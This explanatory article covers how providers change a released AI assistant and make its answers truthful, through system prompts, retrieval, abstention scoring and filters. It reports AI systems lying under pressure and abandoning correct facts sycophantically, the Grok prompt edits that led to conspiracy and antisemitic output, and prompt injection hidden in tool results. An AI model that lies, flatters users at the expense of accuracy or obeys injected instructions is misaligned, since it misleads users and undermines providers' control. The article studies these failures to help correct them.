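# Changing a released AI assistant's behaviour, and making its answers more truthful

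## What can be changed after release, and what counts as a truthful answer

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a service that runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Training on a very large body of writing sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, which then stay fixed while it answers. The company or public body that runs the assistant, its provider, adds other parts around the model, including standing instructions, filters, a search engine and the screen on which the reply appears. The provider can change nearly all of this after release, including the weights.

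A common reason to change a released assistant is that it gives false answers. Whether a change helps depends on why the answers were false and on which properties one wants the assistant to have. "Truthful", "honest", "accurate" and "calibrated" describe four different properties, and a model can have some without the others.

Suppose a user asks an assistant when a tax form is due. For years the deadline was 30 June, but last month the tax office moved it to 31 May. The assistant answers 30 June.

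### The path of a message

The provider's software places a system prompt before the user's question. This text, which the user normally does not see, gives the model the purpose of the service, the tone to take, the subjects to avoid and often today's date. An input filter checks the user's message before the model processes it. The filter lets through a question about a tax form, for example, but can stop or redirect other messages.

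Many assistants then carry out retrieval, in which the software fetches documents (sometimes using a search query written by the model) and pastes passages from them into the model's input. The model therefore receives one long text containing the instructions, the fetched passages, the conversation so far and the question. It generates a reply a fragment of a word at a time. An output filter checks the reply, either during generation or at the end. A filter that looks for dangerous content won't block "30 June", so the user gets the wrong date.

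Nothing the user writes during a conversation changes the model's weights. If the user replies that the deadline has moved, that sentence stays in the input for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't affect the answers other people get. Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, but those notes are also just text in the input. Only the provider can make a lasting correction for everyone, and it can do so at any of these points. The times below are rough orders of magnitude, and careful testing can lengthen all of them.

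| Point in the path | What the provider can change | How soon it takes effect | Changes the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The wording of the standing instructions | Minutes | No |
| Input filter | A rule, a threshold, or the classifier itself | Minutes for a rule or threshold, days or more for a new classifier | No |
| Retrieved documents | Which sources the software searches, and when | Minutes to hours | No |
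| Model, through retraining | The weights, by fine-tuning (further training of the existing model) | Days to months | Yes |
| Model, while it runs | Its internal activity, by adding a chosen direction to it (activation steering) | Minutes, once researchers have found a direction that works | No |
| Output filter | As for the input filter | As for the input filter | No |
| Reply on the screen | Links to sources, warnings | Hours to days | No |

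The obvious way to correct the deadline is to put the tax office's current page where retrieval will find it. Retraining a model to correct one date would be excessive, and the date might change again before the retrained model was ready. Retraining can also change more of the model's behaviour than anything else in the table, for better or worse. OpenAI had to withdraw an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update had made the model flatter its users.

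A filter uses a classifier, a model that scores how well a text fits a category, for instance from 0 to 1 for "dangerous medical advice". The provider chooses a threshold, and the filter acts on every text that scores above it. The hit rate is the share of unacceptable texts that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. Because acceptable messages vastly outnumber unacceptable ones, a filter with even a low false-alarm rate can stop many acceptable messages. If 100 of 100,000 messages are unacceptable, a filter with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% stops 90 unacceptable messages and 999 acceptable ones.

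### Truthful, honest, accurate, calibrated

A model's answer is truthful if its claims are true or if it is some form of "I don't know". An answer is honest if it matches what the model represents as true, even if that is wrong. Suppose the tax office moved a deadline from 30 June after the model's training data ended, and nothing in the model's input mentions the change. The answer "30 June" would then be honest but false. "I am not certain of this year's date, so check with the tax office" would be truthful. An assistant that gave this kind of reply to every question would also be truthful, so truthfulness alone does not make an assistant useful. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

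Honesty is harder to test than truth, because the tester must first find out what the model represents as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each test item concerns a plain factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about it neutrally three times, and add two related questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers are consistent, they treat the result as the model's belief. They also give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, that sets up a situation where the truth would conflict with another aim, for example in drafting a press statement. A second language model extracts what each output asserts about the proposition, and a short program compares the assertion made under pressure with the belief. A contradiction counts as a lie. The researchers separately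 record cases where the model evades the question under pressure or has no stable belief.

"Belief" here means only what the model consistently answers when it is not under pressure. Ren and colleagues do not try to settle whether a language model believes things as a person does. They excluded pressure prompts that offer new evidence, because a model that changes its answer in response to "recent studies show" may have revised its belief rather than lied.

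In this scheme, accuracy is how well the model's beliefs match the facts, and it can change independently of honesty. Across 27 models available in early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The ten models whose lying rates they listed contradicted their own beliefs in 27% to 63% of cases. The researchers also tried two remedies, which helped only partly.

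Those models are now old, and scores have risen a great deal. On the leaderboard that accompanies the benchmark, Scale Labs' *MASK*, the best models had reached about 96% by October 2026. This score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so it also counts evasions and missing beliefs in the model's favour. These make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses across models. If the top models fall in that range too, they are plainly honest in perhaps 60 to 70% of cases and noncommittal in most of the rest. The pressure prompts were also written to trip up seven particular models from 2024, not the newer ones now being tested. The automatic labels are noisy too. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

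Calibration concerns a model's confidence, which honesty and accuracy do not take into account. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as getting a model's probabilities to reflect its true likelihood of being correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 75% confidence, about three quarters of them are right. Such a model may know very little, as long as its confidence is low where its knowledge is poor. A model can also be right 95% of the time and still be completely certain of the 5% it gets wrong, which is a problem if people ask it about things like deadlines.

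### Four causes of a false answer

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of the research, sorts the causes of false answers by whether they arise in the training data, in the training process, or when the model answers. Someone repairing a released assistant will probably find it more useful to sort them by what would have to change. The model may lack the fact, it may have the fact but give a different answer, its sources may be wrong, or its instructions may push it towards a false answer.

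In the deadline case so far, the model lacks a fact, because the tax office moved the date after the model's training data ended. Training the model to be more honest would not help, because it already reports the information it has. It needs either a document with the new date or enough doubt to abstain (decline to answer). But a model doesn't always simply have or lack a fact, since it may be able to supply the fact in one language and not in another. A November 2026 study by UNESCO and University College London, which put climate questions to AI models in 13 languages, found average accuracy of 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026).

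A model can have a fact and still answer wrongly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) showed this in *HACK* with three small open models from 2023 and 2024. They picked questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then reworded the prompts, without tricks or threats, and collected the cases where the same model now answered wrongly. To check that these errors differed from ignorance, they altered the models' internal activity in a way that should help only if the model has the right answer. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the models had, and less than 8% of the errors on facts they lacked. The models made some of the errors on known facts with high confidence, so checking for low confidence would not have caught those.

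Pushback from users is probably the most common reason a model abandons a correct answer. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. UNESCO and University College London tested it on a large scale in their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, presented on 16 November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. On established climate facts, the best models were right 88 to 96% of the time. In one experiment, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Global Issues reported that all 15 gave way, and that some ended up endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31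 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement.

That last figure means that when a model did give in, it usually did so at once, not that the models reversed eight in ten of their correct answers. Reversing that many from a starting point near 90% would have lowered accuracy by something like 70 points. Every model changed some answers, and none of the coverage suggests that any model changed all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) makes this point in urging readers not to turn the result into a general failure rate.

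The early concessions are also the most telling, because "I don't think that's right" contains no evidence. A model that changes its answer after reading fabricated evidence has at least been given an apparent reason, and one could argue that its belief changed by the standard of the MASK benchmark. In the deadline case, the equivalent of an early concession would be an assistant that correctly answers 31 May, then apologises for the mistake when the user says the deadline has always been 30 June.

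Retrieval brings a different risk, since a model that accurately repeats a wrong document gives a wrong answer. If the assistant had searched for the deadline and found last year's guidance, it would have answered 30 June and linked to that guidance as its source. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found something similar when it tested chatbots on false claims circulating online. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months, including several models saying that an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window was genuine. In some cases the chatbots gave the correct answer days later, often citing the charity's own articles, while in others they kept giving incorrect information. Providers seldom retrain a model within days to correct an error about one photograph, so the corrected answers most likely came from new information on the web rather than a change to the model.

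The provider's own instructions can also produce a falsehood. A system prompt might tell the assistant to answer only from a company handbook that still gives the old date of 30 June, or to hide the fact that the rules have changed. The MASK benchmark tests the second kind of instruction. According to Scale Labs, in 27% of the items in the benchmark's private set, the system prompt gives the model facts in confidence and encourages it to tell the user something different. If the provider wants the assistant to tell the truth, it can fix the problem by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions.

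Any of the four causes can produce the same sentence, so an outsider can't tell from the answer which one was responsible. Bot Mutiny cites an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots in which 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. That percentage doesn't show whether the chatbots lacked the current rules or had retrieved old pages. The provider can find out much more easily, because it can read the system prompt and the retrieved passages, remove each in turn, and ask again. The causes can also overlap. If a model lacks the new date and also retrieves an old page, fixing only one of these problems may not change the answer.

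### When abstaining pays

If a model lacks a fact and no document supplies it, the best available answer is "I don't know". Whether a model learns to give that answer depends on how people score it. Kalai and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know" and sometimes scores better. Developers who use such tests to choose between models therefore favour models that guess.

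The repair is to charge for mistakes. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how sure one wants the model to be. Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being right. Then the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this expected score is greater than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying both sides by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t. So with this penalty, answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t.

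If t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives it as 2, a misprint.) A model that is 90% likely to be right can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60% it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, both options have an expected score of 0. Raising t to 0.9 raises the penalty to 9. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty, as in an ordinary exam, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making.

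Other researchers write the same rule with different numbers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests assistants that rely on retrieval, sets the penalty at 4 points, which makes the break-even confidence 80%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, which is the rule above with every score multiplied by 1 − t. It adds a warning, which applies to every version, that the rule gives the model an incentive to abstain when unsure but no estimate of how likely it is to be right.

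The scoring rule depends on the model's confidence being calibrated. If a model is 90% confident across a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, following the rule at t = 0.75 means answering them all and losing an average of 0.6 points per question. For example, the old tax deadline of 30 June appeared in years of documents, so a model might well be 95% confident in it, and under the rule it should then answer.

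A provider also cannot simply state the rule in the prompt and expect the model to apply it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried this with 12 versions of small open models. At t = 0.75, all of them scored worse than a model that abstained on every question. The models responded to the mention of abstaining but hardly at all to the threshold. A line telling them to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

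Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain this. In a separate probe, Moon gave the models both the rule and the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon notes that in a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by never answering.

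Alternatively, an ordinary program can decide whether to answer, instead of the model. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its own answer was correct, used already graded questions to convert the reply into a probability, and had a program apply the threshold t. Raising t could then only reduce the number of questions answered, as it should. At t = 0.5, this method clearly beat instructing the model to answer or abstain. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, the method did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75.

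## Rewriting the system prompt

The quickest way to correct the tax deadline for every user is to add a sentence to the system prompt, such as "This form is now due on 31 May, not 30 June." Providers often make repairs like this. In 2025 the writer Drew Breunig found many "hotfixes", as he called them, in the 17,000-word system prompt of Anthropic's assistant Claude. These passages dealt with problems that had appeared after release. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, one of them added the fact that Donald Trump was president, which was newer than Claude's training data.

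### Why a system prompt cannot enforce anything

The system prompt is text at the start of the model's input, with markers showing that it comes from the provider. The model uses the whole input to calculate how likely each possible next fragment is, and the system prompt shifts those likelihoods. The new sentence makes "31 May" a far more likely answer and "30 June" a far less likely one, but the model can still produce "30 June" because it does not execute the prompt as a computer executes a program.

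Changing the prompt can greatly change a model's answers while its weights stay the same. In an extreme case reported in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the open model Gemma 3 27B got 99.0% of a set of general factual questions right with no text before them, and 11.8% after a prompt declaring an "opposite day".

Developers train models to rank the provider's text above the user's, an ordering usually called the instruction hierarchy. Training makes the model likely to respect the hierarchy but doesn't guarantee it, and the training signal can be wrong. Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that when a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, judge models tend to rate the answer that obeys the user higher. On one group of short, simple conflicts, most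 of the judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Using such a judge as the source of a reward signal would train the model to put the user's request above the system prompt.

The system prompt also competes with the rest of the input for the model's attention. For each fragment it writes, a model assigns weights to the earlier fragments, and these weights always add up to 1. More weight on the conversation or on a fetched document therefore leaves less for the instructions. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) describe instruction following as this kind of competition in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. When they artificially raised the weight a small model gave its instructions, it followed them at least as well as before, and often better. Their theory also predicts that too large a boost makes the model neglect details it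 needs from the user's message.

### Conflicts, long lists and long conversations

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested models on 499 scenarios in which a user asks for something the system prompt forbids, such as saying a banned word or leaving a required detail out of a summary. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average. GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1%, and the open model Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, models passed 96.6% of the tests, so most of the failures came from the conflict rather than an inability to do the task.

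The averages combine kinds of rule that models followed at very different rates. Models stayed on a permitted topic 97.1% of the time. When the user wanted required details left out of a report, models kept them 68.7% of the time, which is a worry for any provider that relies on the prompt to keep a warning or qualification in an answer. Models obeyed a ban on using any tools 53.2% of the time.

Stricter wording helps models follow a rule, up to a point. Models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. Adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. When the researchers also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the score dropped to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. That drop is hard to interpret because a model now had to both follow the rule and give the right refusal to pass.

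McCauley and colleagues also tested instructions hidden in material that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. Models resisted these less often, in 69.6% of cases on average. A detailed warning in the system prompt that such material is untrusted raised the resistance rate from 63.4% to 76.2%, so the warning is worth including, although about a quarter of the attempts still succeeded.

Some models barely rank instructions by source. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, vocabulary and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some favoured neither. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the system prompt had more effect on larger models. A provider that switches to a different model can't assume its old instructions will have the same effect.

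Instructions can also fail because there are too many of them, even when none conflict. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, obeyed a limit on the number of characters per line of code 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only instruction. When it was given alongside five other instructions, those rates fell to 20% and 2%.

Newer models can follow more rules at once, but they still have a limit. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as a word count, a fixed closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule for three of the models.

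| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model that keeps each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, will keep all of 80 rules only 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45% of the time. But if Claude Sonnet 5 had kept each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, it would have written a perfect essay about 0.938⁴ ≈ 77% of the time, but it did so only 24% of the time. The extra rules were mostly of the easier kind, so the average rule should have been easier to keep. On the other hand, fitting dozens of required words into one short essay is harder than each of those rules looks on its own. The test is also harsher than most real system prompts, where many rules apply only to certain questions.

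A stricter measurement gives a similar order of magnitude. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of independent rules. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the text contained as many words to replace as possible.

Long conversations cause a different problem, because the system prompt becomes a shrinking part of the input. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises the research on this. In 2024 Li and colleagues found significant drift from the instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and suspected that the prompt received less attention as more text followed it. In 2026 Robinette and colleagues also found that compliance fell with length, in models of several designs. Forgetting does not fully explain this,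 since *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes models that can repeat their constraints on request and still break them.

It's less clear how far the decline goes. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports experiments in which drift levelled off instead of growing with every turn, and occasional reminders of the goal made it settle at a lower level. A provider can therefore have its software repeat the most important instructions during a long conversation.

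However, reminders about tone or format may not protect factual answers. In the same tests that included the "opposite day" prompt, a conversation about chakras (centres of energy in some spiritual traditions) cut Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on questions about chakras from 77.8% to zero. Its accuracy on general facts fell only to 95.0%, so a provider that checked the model with ordinary trivia after such a conversation would notice little change.

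### Three edits to Grok in 2025

A change to the system prompt reaches every user at once, even if the change is bad. Three times in 2025, bad changes reached users of Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

In February, users reading Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left public, found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had followed it for a short time. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it. He also said that xAI reversed it "immediately" once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). A prompt can damage truthfulness without containing a false statement. This one removed evidence on one side of a question and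 left the model to answer from the rest.

The second edit was much easier to notice. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim without good evidence, in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, by Kachwala for Reuters, reported that users shared screenshots. Platformer reported that the replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI took until late the next day to explain them.

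In a statement that VentureBeat printed, xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. xAI said the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", but did not give the wording. Grok output the purported text of the instruction to a user, but a model's account of its own prompt may be another hallucination. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks on changes to them, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

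In July xAI changed the prompt on purpose. Musk announced on Friday 4 July that Grok had improved "significantly", and that weekend xAI updated the prompt to instruct Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated", and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", praising Adolf Hitler and posting antisemitic stereotypes. Users again noticed first. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims that same day, roughly two days after the update, and by the afternoon Grok had stopped posting text replies, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*.

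xAI later apologised and blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. It said an outdated instruction had slipped in and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. The revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, now on condition that Grok backed them with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. So xAI evidently thought that this sentence could stay if it was worded more strictly, and that the mirroring had done more of the damage. Outsiders can't check this, since the instructions changed together.

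The July prompt contained a condition that should have prevented the posts, because nothing Grok wrote about Jewish surnames was "well substantiated". But the condition was only part of the input text, and the rest of the input outweighed it. Someone reading the new instructions before release might have expected ruder answers about politics, but hardly praise for Hitler. To discover the problem, the developers would have had to run the new prompt on realistic posts and read the replies.

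### What instructions do to accuracy

A provider that wants truthful answers can ask for them in the system prompt. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, lists several examples. One tells the assistant to "stick to the truth", and another asks it to avoid "speculation or invention of new facts". Such requests can help when something in the input causes the model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. *Who's Asking?* (2025) looked at how the accuracy of Claude models changes when users describe themselves before asking a factual question. A system prompt that called the model "an objective question-answering assistant" generally reduced those changes.

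The same approach is much less effective against sycophancy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2024. One prompt put correctness first and another contained explicit guards against sycophancy. Even with the best prompt for each model, GPT-4o mini gave the sycophantic answer to 89.0% of the test questions and Llama to 77.2%. The models had to choose between two answers, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary conversation, and newer models may respond better. An honesty instruction also helped only partly on the MASK benchmark.

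Permission to say "I don't know" has a far larger effect. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The first prompt only asked for an answer. The second told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The third, also called I-CALM, asked for a confidence score, listed the points for each outcome (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining), and added five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table converts the results into answers per 100 questions (rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding).

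| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, answer only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" allowed | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answer only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" allowed | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |

With the simple permission, GPT-5 mini avoided nearly nine tenths of its wrong answers but lost about half of its right ones. The older Llama 3 8B abstained on almost every question. Which prompt is better for GPT-5 mini depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the simple permission and I-CALM both score about 16 points per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, which corresponds to wanting 75% confidence before answering, the simple permission scores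 about 3 and I-CALM about -24. The simple permission would therefore be the better choice for questions about tax deadlines, but probably not for a pub quiz.

Models respond too little to the numbers in such a prompt. Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which should make a model answer only when it is more than 99% sure, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same with ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and penalties from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the models still answered almost every question, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing. When a program made that decision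 from the model's stated confidence instead, GPT-5 mini's average score under high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where never answering scores 0. The program used the model's confidence far better than the model did, but that confidence was still too high for answering to score better than never answering.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told them to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen models abstained more as the threshold rose. The same wording hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction. With 13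 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, though it should have abstained on every question.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold itself, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty from which the model would have had to work out the threshold. This can't fully explain the difference, since the small open models that Moon tested ignored thresholds stated outright. A provider has to measure how a given sentence affects a given model, and measure again after changing the sentence or the model.

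Even when an abstention instruction works very well, it can also suppress correct answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that the three OpenAI models tested started with hallucination rates of 30 to 50% on a set of test items. One such instruction reduced GPT-4o's rate to zero, but GPT-4o then also declined to answer 10% of the questions it could have answered.

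Instructions about style can also change accuracy unintentionally. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models with neutral system prompts and with prompts asking for brief answers. The request for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of them, by up to 20%. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) seems to conflict with this result, reporting that the instruction "Please write as concisely as possible" lowered correctness by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

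The most likely reason for the difference is the questions. Some questions in *Phare* assume something false. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, a story that came from a satirical website. A true answer has to explain that no such plan exists, which takes more words than naming a country, so an instruction to be brief works against it. When a question has a short true answer, such as a date, brevity does little harm. A provider could ask for short answers except when the question contains a mistake, but that exception gives the model one more instruction to follow.

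Asking for a friendly tone has less predictable effects. Shi and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth in every answer cut GPT-4o mini's score on the trivia collection TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional subjects and directness on factual ones gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt for constant warmth halved the score on medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%, but raised the score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because its length and detail encouraged the model to work in steps.

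### A missing fact and a wrong belief

The sentence about 31 May works because it puts the answer into the input, and models are very good at finding an answer there. Eliav tested this with an encyclopedia of a fictional universe, whose facts could not have been in any model's training data. In texts of up to about 64,000 tokens (the units of text that models process, each roughly three quarters of an English word), all five models found 98 to 100% of the facts, whatever the formatting. In longer texts, accuracy fell unevenly. At the 128,000-token level, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 82 to 87% of the facts in three formats and 38% in plain text.

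The provider had to know about the new deadline to write the sentence, and the sentence corrects only that deadline. If the tax office has also changed a penalty or a form number, the assistant will still get those wrong. General knowledge consists of millions of such facts, too many to fit in a prompt, and the provider doesn't know which ones the model lacks. The provider also has to update or remove the sentence when the deadline next changes, or the hotfix will cause false answers.

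The instruction "Be accurate" contains no information about tax deadlines. To follow it, the model would have to separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones using only its training and its input. If it is confident in a wrong deadline, such as 30 June, it will treat that date like any correct date it is equally confident in. Asking it to be careful can help with answers it is unsure of, which is why permission to abstain removes so many errors, but it doesn't help the model identify its confident errors. Simhi and colleagues found that when a model has learned a fact but confidently gets it wrong, the error recurs more consistently across differently worded prompts than its other errors do.

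### What a long prompt costs

The model has to process the system prompt for every request. A prompt of 3,000 tokens on 100 million requests comes to

3,000 × 100,000,000 = 300,000,000,000,

or 300 billion input tokens, before any discount. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that is $300,000. Caching reduces the bill. Since every request begins with the same text, the provider's computers can store the result of processing it once and reuse it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill falls to about $30,000. The stored result is only good up to the first difference between two requests, so anything that varies, such as the user's name, should come after the fixed text.

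If the sentence about the deadline takes 20 tokens, it adds 2 billion tokens over the same 100 million requests, nearly all of which come from people who aren't asking about tax. A prompt of 17,000 words is roughly 22,000 tokens, or 2.2 trillion over 100 million requests. Formatting also adds length. In Eliav's encyclopedia, headings and bullet points added 26% to the length of the plain text, and tables added 37%. In the test with long lists of rules, this kind of formatting gave no model a reliable advantage over plain text.

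Hotfixes can interfere with each other. Each new one competes with the existing ones for the model's attention, and some contradict each other in ways nobody notices when adding them, as "be brief" and "correct the user's mistakes" do. The employee who adds a rule will usually check that it works, but it may make the model worse at following an older rule in a conversation about something else. A provider can limit this by deleting hotfixes that a newer model no longer needs, and by using an ordinary program to enforce any rule that such a program can check, such as a ban on a particular word.

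## Filters that block or redirect answers

A sentence in the system prompt only makes "30 June" an unlikely answer. A provider that wants to be sure users never see that answer can use a filter, which works regardless of what the model has written.

### From text to action

A filter can score the user's message, the model's reply or both together, using a fixed rule or a classifier. When the score passes a threshold, the filter can block the reply and show an error, replace it with a fixed message, redirect the user to a website, or send the exchange to a slower and more accurate model for a second check.

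Most assistants display a reply while the model is still generating it, so an output filter updates its score after each token and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold. By then the user has already seen the beginning. A software fault can also delay the stop. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested the filters they had built for Anthropic's Claude, a fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply, which at first looked like a failure of the classifier itself.

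The simplest way to score a text is with a fixed rule that gives 1 if the text contains certain words and 0 if it doesn't. A rule against replies containing "30 June" takes minutes to write and needs almost no computation to run. But it would also block "the deadline used to be 30 June but is now 31 May" and any reply about a birthday on 30 June. It would also let through "the last day of June".

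A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled, so it can score "the last day of June" much like "30 June". The kind that needs the least computation is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion.

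A single alarming word can briefly raise a probe's score, so Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on the average score over 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2 each, on a scale where 0 means that harm is as likely as not. The average is (8 − 30)/16 ≈ −1.4, so the one word does not stop the reply.

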